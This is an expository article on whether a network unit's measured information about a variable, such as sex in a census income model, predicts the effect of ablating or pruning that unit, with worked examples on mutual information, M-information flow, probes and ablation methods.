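# Whether a unit's measured information about a variable predicts the effect of removing the unit from a neural network

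## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple components called units. A researcher can study one unit's role in producing the output in two ways. She can record the unit's values while the network runs and calculate how much information they carry about a variable, such as the correct answer or a person's sex. Or she can remove the unit and see how the output changes. Removal is the more direct test, but each removal is a separate experiment, while recording can cover every unit at once without changing the network. The question is whether the information measured from the recording predicts the effect of the removal.

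Neuroscientists face this question when they decide where to stimulate a brain, and engineers face it when they remove units from a network to make it smaller or less biased. It also arises throughout mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms a person can follow. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it.

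### A network that predicts income

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, examined this question in a network small enough to draw by hand. They trained it on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its three inputs were education, weekly working hours and age.

Sex was not among the inputs. But if men and women in the data differ in their hours or schooling, an observer could guess a person's sex better than chance from the values of a unit that combines those inputs. The hope is that deleting the unit that reveals sex most clearly would make the predictions depend less on sex while keeping them about as accurate.

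The target variable, written M, is the variable whose influence on the output is in question. In this example, M is sex. The true income class can also be a target variable, and Venkatesh and colleagues tracked both because they wanted to remove the bias without losing accuracy.

The network has three layers. The input layer holds the three numbers that describe a person. The middle, or hidden, layer has three units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Here the function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The result is the unit's activation. Two output units, one for each income class, do the same with the three hidden activations, and the network predicts the class with the larger output. There are nine weights into the hidden layer and six out of it. Training adjusts the weights and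 constants until the predictions fit the data, and they don't change afterwards.

A trained network of this type is deterministic, so the same person always produces the same activations. But if a person is drawn at random from the dataset, the activation of a hidden unit is a random variable with a probability distribution, just as the person's age is. Ordinary statistics can then describe how the activation relates to the person's sex.

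### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain a bit as one yes-or-no question: the entropy of a variable is, roughly, the average number of such questions someone needs to find out its value. For a variable X with possible values x, the formula is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

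A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains in X, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the same whichever of the two variables is known, and it is zero only if they are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, it also captures nonlinear relationships.

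The census data give a worked case. Venkatesh and colleagues did not use the records as they came. They drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of high and low earners, but skewed it so that two thirds of the men had high incomes and two thirds of the women had low ones. (When they balanced all four groups, the trained network showed very little bias, which left nothing to remove.) The probabilities in the skewed sample are, to within a few records:

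| | Income below $50,000 | Income of $50,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/2 |
| Women | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Half the people have high incomes, so the entropy of income is 1 bit. Among men the split is one third to two thirds, which has an entropy of (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) = 0.918 bits. Among women the split is reversed, which has the same entropy, so the conditional entropy of income given sex is also 0.918 bits. The mutual information between sex and income is therefore 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits.

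Although that is a small amount of information, someone who guesses income from sex alone is right two times in three in this sample, compared with one time in two for a coin toss. A few hundredths of a bit reported for a single unit may likewise reflect a noticeable dependence.

Conditional mutual information asks the same question with a third variable already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

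Knowing Z can decrease or increase the information that X and Y share. Timme and Lapish illustrate both cases with coins. If three fair coins always land alike, any two of them share 1 bit, but they share none once the third is known, because the third determines how they landed. If two fair coins are independent and a third shows heads exactly when at least one of them does, the first two share no information until the third is known, and then they share 0.19 bits.

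This kind of growth matters for networks because a layer can hold information that can't be found in any single unit. *Defining and Inferring Flows of Information in Neural Circuits*, a short account of the research behind the income experiment, describes a message M spread over two brain areas. One area holds M plus independent noise, and the other holds only that noise. If the noise is large, neither area reveals much about M on its own, but subtracting the noise from the first area's signal recovers M exactly. Conditional mutual information captures this, and it is the basis of M-information flow, the measure that Venkatesh and colleagues used to score units.

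The probabilities in these formulas come from counting how often each value occurs, but an activation such as 0.53476 may never occur twice. Researchers therefore usually sort activations into a limited number of bins and count how many fall in each. *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (2022), for example, records each neuron's activations over a set of examples, bins them and computes the neuron's entropy from the bin frequencies.

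Binning does more than simplify the calculation. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that in a deterministic network with functions such as the sigmoid, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights. Information about sex cannot be infinite, since sex has at most 1 bit of entropy, but using exact activations can cause a similar problem. If each person in a dataset produced a slightly different activation in every unit, any unit's exact activation would identify the person and therefore their sex, so every unit would score the full entropy of sex. Any figure for the information in a unit therefore depends partly on the width of the bins.

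### Observing a value and setting it

Everything so far concerns an unmodified network. Suppose one hidden unit has high activations mostly for men, and the network predicts a high income for most people whose activation is high. We can't infer from this pattern of co-occurrence what would happen if someone overwrote the activation with a high value for everybody, including women, and let the output layer compute from there.

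In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use different notation for the two quantities. They write p(y | h) for the distribution of the output y among inputs for which the representation h has a certain value, and p(y | do(h := v)) for the distribution of y when someone sets h to v and leaves the rest of the computation intact. The distinction comes from Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above.

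This is because different wirings can produce the same observations. Joshi and colleagues describe a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. The layer might cause the refusal, or an earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. The recordings would look the same in either case. Weekly hours could be such a concept in the income network. A unit that rises with hours would correlate with predicted income even if the output layer gave it almost no weight, as long as another unit passed information about hours to the output layer.

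Much of the evidence about networks is observational in this sense. A common tool is the probe, a separate classifier that researchers train to read a variable from recorded activations without altering the network. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal activations, warns that claims about such reasoning often rest on readouts like these, with no test of whether the observed structure drives the model's performance.

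Measured information can understate or overstate a component's causal effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with patching, which replaces activations with ones recorded on another input, in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that correspond to objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

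### Ablation and pruning

The most important intervention for this question is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with a fixed or uninformative value to see what changes. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) define the effect of ablation as the difference between the network's performance with the unit intact and its performance with the unit ablated. They require that the rest of the network stay the same and that the replacement value carry no information about the current input.

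Zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation all meet both conditions. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to the unit's activation on another, randomly drawn input. Adding random noise to the activation does not meet both conditions, because the result still depends on the original value.

All of these remove the same information, but they can have very different effects. Take an invented unit whose activation *a* is 4 for every woman and 6 for every man. The network computes the score 0.5*a* + *r* − 2.5, where *r* is what the other units contribute, and predicts a high income when the score is above zero. Let *r* be −1, −0.25, 0.25 or 1, equally often for women and for men, and let people really have high incomes exactly when *r* is positive. With equal numbers of women and men, the arithmetic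 gives:

| | Women predicted high | Men predicted high | I(sex; prediction) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit intact | 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| Mean ablation (*a* = 5) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Zero ablation (*a* = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |

Mean ablation removes only the difference between women and men. Zero ablation also lowers everyone's score by two or three points, so nobody gets a high prediction any more. Both remove the dependence on sex, but after zero ablation it is gone because the network's predictions no longer differ between people.

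Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of useful information and "spoofing" for the damage that the replacement value itself does by making later layers treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in training. They propose optimal ablation, which keeps spoofing small by using whichever constant does the least harm. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the harm under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the harm under zero ablation and 33.0% of the harm under mean ablation, so most of what the older methods measured there was spoofing.

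Whether setting a unit's output to zero or to its mean does less damage seems to depend on the network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found zero significantly less damaging. A likely reason is that units in such networks often output exactly zero, so the next layer was trained with many zero inputs. In transformers, the design behind current language models, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero more damaging. All components of a transformer read from and write to one shared running total, so zeroing an irrelevant component's contribution can push later, relevant components outside their normal range.

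*Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues for mean ablation because the mean is the most general estimate of a withheld value, whereas a zero may be highly unusual and so act as a strong signal. Zero ablation is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments, concedes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and repeats the experiments with the mean as a check.

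Pruning permanently removes parts of a network, usually to shrink or edit it. To prune a unit, an engineer sets all its outgoing weights to zero. The next layer receives the unit's activation multiplied by these weights, so the computation is the same as under zero ablation. Venkatesh and colleagues pruned single connections as well as whole units, and in some experiments they shrank the weights gradually. Engineers often retrain a network after pruning, which lets the remaining units make up for the loss. The final performance then reflects both the removal and the retraining, which violates the condition that everything else stays fixed.

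Ablation can also be single or cumulative. In a single ablation, the experimenter removes one unit, measures performance, and restores the unit before removing the next. In a cumulative ablation, the experimenter removes units in the order of some ranking, without restoring them, and measures performance along the way. The two methods can give different results because a unit that has little effect when removed alone may be essential once other units are gone.

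### What counts as an effect

The simplest outcome to measure is accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Loss, the quantity that training minimises, is more sensitive because it rises when the network becomes less confident in a right answer, even if no prediction changes. Researchers can compute loss against the true labels or, as Li and Janson prefer, against the intact network's own predictions. The two can give opposite results. Mean ablation of the invented unit changes the prediction for a quarter of the people and corrects an error each time, so the removal counts as an improvement when measured against the labels but as damage when measured against the original predictions.

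For the income question, the natural outcome is the mutual information between M and the prediction. It is zero when the network predicts high incomes for men and women at the same rate, a condition known in the fairness literature as demographic parity.

In the skewed census sample, a network cannot achieve both perfect accuracy and parity. A network that classified everyone correctly would reproduce the table of incomes, so its predictions would share 0.082 bits of information with sex. For its predictions to be independent of sex, the network would have to predict high incomes at the same rate for both sexes. Because the true rates are two thirds and one third, it would then misclassify at least one person in six. A removal that lowers bias may therefore also lower accuracy, even if the edit is precise. Studies that report only one of these outcomes are hard to interpret.

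### Why anyone wants a prediction

The income network has three hidden units, so there are seven ways to remove one or more of them. A computer can quickly test all seven, without anyone having to predict the effects. With a hundred units, there are more than 10³⁰ possible removals. Researchers can still test units one at a time in large networks, but they cannot test every combination, so they need some way to decide which ones to try.

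Testing by intervention is much harder in a brain, which is the case Venkatesh and colleagues had in mind. Their example is the reward circuit, where biases play a part in addiction and depression, and where surgeons have begun to implant electrodes for long-term stimulation. Neuroscientists can record from many sites, but in a typical study they intervene at only a few, usually one. Each intervention requires a lot of data and may be irreversible. If recordings could narrow down the candidates, experimenters could intervene only to confirm the best ones.

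Recordings that cover a whole circuit at once are still rare, so the researchers used artificial networks as a stand-in. A network trained on skewed data resembles the circuit in that it has learned both a wanted and an unwanted association. The researchers were not looking for the best way to make predictions fair. If a network can be retrained, penalising bias during training will probably work better, but that gives no guidance on which part of an existing circuit to change.

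No theorem guarantees that recordings can provide such guidance, and it is a standard result in causal inference that observation alone does not, in general, determine the effects of interventions. The open question is how well recordings predict these effects in trained networks. This involves two claims. The first is that if a unit carries a lot of information about M, removing it will substantially change the output or the output's dependence on M. If so, a researcher can use recordings to choose which units to target. The second is that if a unit carries no information about M, removing it will not change the output's dependence on M. This would let her rule out such units without intervening on them.

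## Measures of how much a unit depends on a target variable

Both claims depend on a measure of how much information a unit carries about M. Researchers use several such measures, which can rank the same units in opposite orders. Some use recordings of only one unit at a time. M-information flow also uses the other units in the layer, so it detects information that the single-unit measures miss, but it takes far more compute.

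### Measures that use one unit at a time

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) computed three such measures for image classifiers in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They sorted each unit's activations into bins and treated the bin as a random variable, written T here. Their target variable M was the class of the image, but the formulas also apply to sex or any other variable with a limited number of values.

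Output entropy, H(T), measures how much a unit's binned output varies across images, and does not involve M. It is zero if every image puts the unit in the same bin, and largest if the images spread evenly over the bins. Engineers have used it to choose units for pruning, because a unit whose output hardly varies can pass on little information about the input. But high entropy does not show that a unit carries information about the class, because its output may vary with something unrelated to the class, such as the brightness of the background.

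Mutual information with the class, I(T;M), leaves out this irrelevant variation. It can't exceed H(T), so a unit with low entropy also has low mutual information. But it is an average over all classes, weighted by how common they are, so a unit that identifies a single uncommon class gets a low score even if it does so perfectly.

Amjad and colleagues wanted a measure that would pick out such units. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a class m it is

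D(m) = Σ p(t|m) log₂ (p(t|m)/p(t)),

where p(t) is the share of all images that put the unit in bin t, and p(t|m) is the share among images of class m. KL selectivity is the largest D(m) over all the classes. Mutual information is the average of the same D(m), weighted by class frequency, so KL selectivity is never smaller than mutual information. (Amjad and colleagues add that the two are equal only when both are zero. This is a slip: a unit that copies a balanced binary label scores 1 bit on both.)

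KL selectivity uses only the best class, so it ignores a unit's information about the other classes. If one class is so easy to recognise that it determines the score of every unit in a layer, keeping only the highest-scoring units could leave a network that recognises that class but confuses all the others.

The class selectivity index comes from neuroscience. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* defines it as

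(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all the other classes. For a convolutional filter, which produces one activation for each position in the image, the researchers first averaged over the positions. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when all classes have the same mean, to 1, when the unit is active for one class only. It needs no bins, but it discards everything about the activations except their means.

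Some invented units show how much the choice matters. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and each unit is either on (1) or off (0). The formulas then give:

| Unit | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On for cats only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 1 |
| Off for cats only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 0.06 |
| On for five of the ten classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
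| On for a random half of every class | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit that is on only for cats and the unit that is off only for cats carry the same information, yet their selectivity indices are at opposite ends of the range. Their KL selectivity is equal, but it is higher than that of the unit that splits the classes in half, which has the most mutual information. The gap between KL selectivity and mutual information widens with the number of classes. With a hundred classes, a unit that is on only for cats would have 0.08 bits of mutual information, while its KL selectivity would rise to 6.64.

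The selectivity index also depends on a unit's baseline. The unit from the previous section, whose activation is 4 for every woman and 6 for every man, has 1 bit of information about sex, which is enough to identify it perfectly, but its index is only (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2. If the activations were 0 and 2 instead, the index would be 1 but the information would be the same. If the activation were always 1 for men and either 0 or 2, equally often, for women, the index would be 0 because both means would be 1, although the activation would still determine the person's sex.

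Class selectivity and mutual information can disagree in trained networks. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of filters but raised their mutual information with the class. Studies also conflict on whether removing selective units harms a network more than removing other units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests this may be because the studies removed one unit at a time.

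Amjad and colleagues describe two cases in which any measure of this type can be misleading. If two units have identical outputs that reveal the class, both get a high score, although the network could do without either one if the other's outgoing weights were adjusted. If two units reveal the class only in combination, both can score zero.

### Why the other units have to count

The standard example of information that exists only in combination is the exclusive-or. Let M be a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1, and let Z be another, independent toss. One unit holds Z. Another holds M ⊕ Z, which is 1 if exactly one of the two tosses is 1. Four cases are then equally likely:

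| M | Z | M ⊕ Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

M is 0 when the two units have the same value and 1 when they differ, so together they determine M. Each unit alone has zero mutual information with M, because M is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that unit's value is. A later unit that compares the two can recover M completely.

In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) built their definition of information flow around this case. They model a brain or a network as nodes that send values along edges at successive time steps. In a feedforward network, the layers correspond to the time steps. They wanted to trace M from the input to the output, so they required that if no edge carries information about M at one step, none does at any later step. They named this the broken telephone property, after the children's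 game.

The condition I(M;X) > 0, where X is the value on an edge, fails the test as a definition of when that edge carries information about M. Under this definition, neither edge in the exclusive-or network would carry information about M at one step, yet M would reappear at the next. Conditional mutual information fixes this case, since I(M; M ⊕ Z | Z) is 1 bit, but it is difficult to decide which other edges to condition on.

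Conditioning on one other edge is not enough. If three edges carry Z₁, Z₂ and M ⊕ Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent coin tosses, any two of them together carry no information about M, but all three determine it. Conditioning on all the other edges also fails. Suppose two edges carry Z and two carry M ⊕ Z. Each edge then has a duplicate among the others, so it adds no information and scores zero, even though the four together determine M.

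Venkatesh and colleagues therefore settled on a definition that allows any conditioning set. An edge with value X has M-information flow if there is some set S of other edges at the same step for which

I(M; X | X_S) > 0,

where X_S stands for the values on the edges in S. The set may be empty, so every edge whose value depends on M by itself qualifies. With this definition, some edge at a given step has M-information flow exactly when the values on all the edges at that step, taken together, depend on M. Venkatesh and colleagues also proved that if an output depends on M, an unbroken path of edges with M-information flow connects it to the input. A researcher who starts from a biased prediction and works backwards will always find such a path.

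Under this definition, the edge that carries Z in the exclusive-or network has M-information flow, although Z came from a coin toss independent of M. Venkatesh and colleagues call a node an "orphan" if it has outgoing M-information flow but none incoming, as the source of Z does. They defend the result by pointing out that swapping the Z and M ⊕ Z columns in the table of cases gives the same four rows in a different order. Recordings of that layer therefore can't be used to tell which of the two values was computed from M, so any measure that uses only those recordings has to count both or neither as carrying information about M.

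### From yes or no to a score

The 2020 definition says only whether an edge has M-information flow, and to choose what to prune, one needs to know how much. For the income network, Venkatesh and colleagues therefore turned the definition into a score. They also moved it from edges to units. In their general model, a node can send a different value along each edge, but a unit in an artificial network sends the same activation everywhere, multiplied by a different weight. Multiplying by a non-zero weight does not change what the activation reveals about M. The score of a unit V is

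F_M(V) = max over S of I(M; X_V | X_S),

where X_V is the unit's activation and S ranges over all sets of other units in its layer, including the empty set. In the exclusive-or example both units score 1 bit. For a balanced binary M, the score always lies between 0 and 1.

To compare individual connections, Venkatesh and colleagues multiplied the unit's score by the absolute value of the connection's weight w:

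F_M(E) = |w| · F_M(V).

They call this heuristic. They reason that a connection with a larger weight has more influence on the unit it leads to, given the same input. That seems reasonable, and it usefully gives a connection with zero weight a score of zero. But the product is no longer a number of bits, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

For example, if the input to a hidden unit in the income network becomes ten times as large, so does the unit's output. An engineer could therefore multiply the unit's constant and all its incoming weights by 10, and divide all its outgoing weights by 10, without changing any of the network's predictions. The unit's own score would stay the same, and so would the effect of pruning any of its connections. But the scores of its incoming connections would rise tenfold, and those of its outgoing connections would fall to a tenth. Training may well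 keep the weights within a layer on a similar scale, but the definition does not require it.

### Redundancy and synergy

The choice of a maximum determines how the score treats information that units share. Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, divides the information that two units A and B hold about M into parts. Each unit may hold unique information, which the other lacks. Redundant information is available from either unit. Synergistic information is available only from both together, as in the exclusive-or. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the parts, but for two units they agree on how the parts add up:

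- I(M;A) = unique to A + redundant
- I(M;A|B) = unique to A + synergistic

Conditioning on B therefore removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. In a layer of two units, the maximum can condition on nothing or on the other unit, so it works out as

F_M(A) = unique to A + the larger of redundant and synergistic.

Venkatesh and colleagues chose the maximum so that the score would include synergy, which it does, but the score does not discount redundancy. Suppose two identical units, A and B, each have 0.3 bits of mutual information with M. Given B, A adds nothing, so I(M;A|B) is 0. But the maximum can condition on the empty set, so both units score 0.3 bits. The layer as a whole has only 0.3 bits, so adding up the scores would count the same information twice. More generally, adding a copy of a unit to a layer does not change the original's score. A high score therefore does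 not indicate whether another unit could take over if this one were removed.

Conditioning on all the other units would give both copies a score of zero. However, this rule failed when each edge had a duplicate, because it can give every unit in a layer a score of zero even though the layer determines M. Measuring redundancy requires a separate quantity, and Amjad and colleagues suggest partial information decomposition. They expect that information unique to one unit may deserve more weight in deep layers, and that synergistic information may deserve more weight in shallow layers.

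### The cost of the maximum

A unit's conditioning set can include or exclude each of the other units in its layer, so a unit in a layer of n units has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible conditioning sets. That is 4 sets for a unit in the hidden layer of the income network, 32 in a layer of 6 units, and 2⁸⁹⁵⁹, a number with 2,697 digits, in a layer of 8,960 units.

The chain rule of information theory saves some of the work. It splits a conditional mutual information into a difference between two ordinary ones:

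I(M; X_V | X_S) = I(M; X_V, X_S) − I(M; X_S).

A program therefore only needs to estimate the mutual information between M and each non-empty group of units. For a layer of 6 units, it can calculate all 192 conditional values from the estimates for 63 groups. The number of groups still roughly doubles with every added unit. When Venkatesh and colleagues moved on to a network that classifies handwritten digits, they kept the computation manageable by giving it hidden layers of 6 units and leaving its 784 input pixels out of the analysis.

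One could limit the search to small conditioning sets. A layer of 8,960 units has about 40 million pairs, which is a large but not impossible number to search. If the mutual information values were exact, a limited search would give a lower bound on the score, because the maximum over some of the sets can't exceed the maximum over all of them. But the bound could be far too low. The example with two coin tosses extends to any number of tosses. If M is mixed with k independent tosses and each toss is stored in its own unit, every conditioning set with fewer than k units gives zero. Any limit on the size of the sets therefore loses the guarantee that the definition was meant to provide.

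### Estimating information from bins

All of these formulas assume known probabilities, but a researcher has to estimate them from a finite set of recordings. Amjad and colleagues used the simplest option, two bins per unit. For units that output zero or a positive number, the bins were "zero" and "above zero". For sigmoid units, whose output lies between 0 and 1, they divided the range at 0.5. With 12,000 validation images of handwritten digits, ten classes and two bins, they had an average of 600 images for each combination of class and bin, which is more than enough to estimate the probabilities by counting. Finer bins hardly changed the results of removing units in order of their scores. However, in sigmoid networks trained on pictures of clothing, KL selectivity rose from the first hidden layer to the second, and this rise was visible only with four or eight bins.

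With two bins, a unit can carry at most 1 bit, while ten equally common classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits. The result also depends on where the boundary between the bins lies. If it is at zero, both values of the unit with activations 4 and 6 fall in the same bin, so its entropy and its mutual information with sex are both measured as zero, even though its activation perfectly predicts sex.

Binning becomes unusable when the conditioning set is large. Twenty units with two bins each have more than a million possible combinations of values. If 12,000 images are scattered over these, many combinations may occur only once, and estimating mutual information from counts then inflates it, just as using exact activations would.

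### Estimating information from a probe's accuracy

Venkatesh and colleagues avoided bins by training probes to predict M from the activations of one or more units. They then converted the probes' accuracy into bits with Fano's inequality, which links the probability of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty about M.

The reasoning is short when M has only two values. Suppose a probe guesses M from the activations X and is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows X also knows the guess. To find out M, she only has to learn whether the guess is wrong, and the entropy of that event is

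H(e) = e log₂ (1/e) + (1 − e) log₂ (1/(1 − e)).

So H(M|X) is at most H(e). If M is balanced, its entropy is 1 bit, and therefore

I(M;X) ≥ 1 − H(e).

A probe with an accuracy of 0.8 has e = 0.2, so the lower bound is 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits. Accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9 give lower bounds of 0.03 and 0.53 bits. If the variable has more than two values, the bound needs an extra term, because knowing that the guess is wrong isn't enough to determine which of the other values is right.

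Sometimes the bound is exact. Guessing sex from income in the skewed census sample is right two times in three, and 1 − H(1/3) is 0.082 bits, the same as the mutual information calculated in the previous section. In other cases the bound is far below the mutual information. For example, a unit that reveals sex with certainty for 60% of people and nothing for the rest carries 0.6 bits. The best possible probe is right for the 60% and for half of the others, an accuracy of 0.8, so the bound is again 0.28 bits. The gap arises because the formula uses only the overall accuracy, not which guesses are certain and which are random.

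A better probe gives a tighter bound, but its accuracy has to be measured on data it has not seen. Venkatesh and colleagues used half of each dataset to train the network and the other half to estimate the flows. They trained each probe on four fifths of that second half and tested it on the remaining fifth, then averaged the results after each fifth had served once as the test set.

### Why the difference of two bounds is not a bound

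M-information flow requires conditional mutual information, which the chain rule expresses as the difference between two terms. Each term is estimated by a lower bound, but the difference between the two estimates can be above or below the true value. It is too high when the subtracted term is underestimated by more than the other term.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Let unit B have the value −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and let M be 0 when B is 0 and 1 otherwise. Let unit A hold the absolute value of B. B determines both A and M, so the true value of I(M;A|B) is 0. On B alone, a probe that can only draw a straight boundary is limited to a single threshold, which is right at most 75% of the time and gives a bound of 0.19 bits. With both A and B, the probe is always right, which gives 1 bit. The estimated difference of 0.81 bits is entirely error.

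The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. If an extra unit contributes only noise and lowers a probe's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.78, the difference is −0.04 bits. Venkatesh and colleagues replaced such values with zero. This does not change a unit's final score, because the maximum already includes the estimate with an empty conditioning set, which is never negative. Overestimates do affect the score, because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

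### Estimating information from correlations

For the handwritten digits, Venkatesh and colleagues needed something faster. They treated M and the activations as if they followed a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. In that case correlations determine the mutual information completely. For a single unit with correlation ρ to M, the formula is

I(M;X) = −½ log₂ (1 − ρ²).

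(Their paper omits the minus sign here, which would make every non-zero result negative. The formula it gives for several units is correct.)

This estimate can be above or below the true value. M is binary, so it cannot be Gaussian. If a binary unit matches a balanced M 80% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, the correlation is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.32 bits, while the true value is 0.28. For correlations above 0.87, the formula gives more than the 1 bit that a balanced binary variable contains. On the census data, Venkatesh and colleagues found that the correlation method overestimated the information but did not change the overall pattern of their pruning results. With this method, estimating the flows and testing the pruning strategies took less than two minutes for each dataset. With a linear probe, the full analysis of 100 small census networks took 1 hour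 25 minutes, including the time to train them.

The shortcut failed on a synthetic dataset with nonlinear relationships. Two of its three features were the product of M and a random quantity that was positive about as often as negative, plus a little noise. When M is 0, such a feature stays close to zero, and when M is 1, it spreads out in both directions. Its average is about the same in both cases, so it barely correlates with M, even though a value far from zero indicates that M is 1. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the correlation method produced erratic results on these data, partly because of numerical errors, and that a linear probe also did very poorly. They switched to a probe with curved decision boundaries, and the full analysis then took 11 hours 34 minutes. On the census data, the curved probe did no better than the linear one, and its estimates varied more.

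These failures matter most for the claim that a researcher can rule out units with no information about M. A lower bound of zero does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may have been too weak to find it. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover treat the detection of flow as a series of statistical tests, one for each conditioning set, and note that such tests are hard in general when the variables are continuous. Running a test for every set also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a unit in a layer of 6 has no flow and a researcher runs all 32 tests with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 80% if the tests were independent. She can lower that chance by making each test stricter, but she is then more likely to miss units that do carry information.

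## Why dependence and effect can come apart

Removing a unit that carries information about M does not always make the output depend less on M, even if the output depended on M before the removal. Venkatesh and colleagues describe the expectation that it will as intuitive, and give counterexamples to both that expectation and its converse. Researchers who use recordings to choose a unit to remove rely roughly on this expectation.

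The inference needs four premises, and a recording of the unit's activation establishes none of them:

- Later layers read the unit.
- No other unit supplies the same information.
- No other path cancels the unit's contribution.
- The replacement value does not change how the network processes its other signals.

Each premise can fail in a network small enough to work out by hand. In the examples below, M is a fair coin toss, written 0 or 1, so it has 1 bit of entropy. The units named in each example make up a whole layer. Removal means zero ablation unless stated otherwise, and its effect is the change in mutual information between M and the output.

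### Information that no later unit reads

Suppose a variable M is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Unit A always equals M, and unit B matches M 80% of the time, with errors equally likely whether M is 0 or 1. The output copies B, and A's outgoing weight is zero. A's M-information flow is 1 bit and B's is 0.28 bits. Removing A doesn't change the output, even though A has the higher flow, while removing B lowers the output's information about M from 0.28 bits to 0.

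This is a version of a counterexample from Venkatesh and colleagues, in which a unit's flow can be arbitrarily large even if all its outgoing weights are zero. A unit could hold information that the network does not use because both received it from the same source. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, note that two parts of a system can share information because of a common past, without any of it passing from one to the other. Weekly hours could be such a common source in the income network.

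A zero weight is easy to spot, and the weighted score for connections would also be zero in this case. But a unit can also have no effect on later units when its outgoing weights are large. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose A's only outgoing connection has a weight of 1 and leads to a unit that computes ReLU(A − 5). A is never above 1, so the later unit always outputs 0. The connection gets a score of 1, but pruning it has no effect. Recordings of the next layer would reveal the problem, because the later unit's output never varies and so carries no information about any variable.

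### Two copies of the same signal

Now let A and B both equal M, so that each unit has the highest possible score, and let the output be 1 when A + B is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The output then equals M, so it carries 1 bit. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the remaining unit still exceeds 0.5 exactly when M is 1. The information is lost only if both units are removed.

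Removing a single redundant unit is not always safe. Suppose the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 1.5. The sum is still 0 or 2, so the output still equals M. If either unit is removed, though, the sum can't exceed 1, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about M. The layer contains the same two copies of M at both thresholds. Venkatesh and colleagues note in their earlier paper on computational systems that the presence of redundancy does not guarantee that the system will use it.

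### Signals that cancel

Let A equal M and B equal −M, and let the output be A + B. The output is always 0, so it carries no information about M, although each unit carries 1 bit. Removing A leaves an output of −M, which carries 1 bit, so the removal creates the dependence the researcher wanted to eliminate. Removing B does the same, and removing both returns the dependence to zero.

In a network that predicts income, for example, one unit might raise the score for men while another lowers it by the same amount, so the network as a whole treats both sexes alike. In recordings, either unit would look like a source of bias, but removing only one of them would make the network biased.

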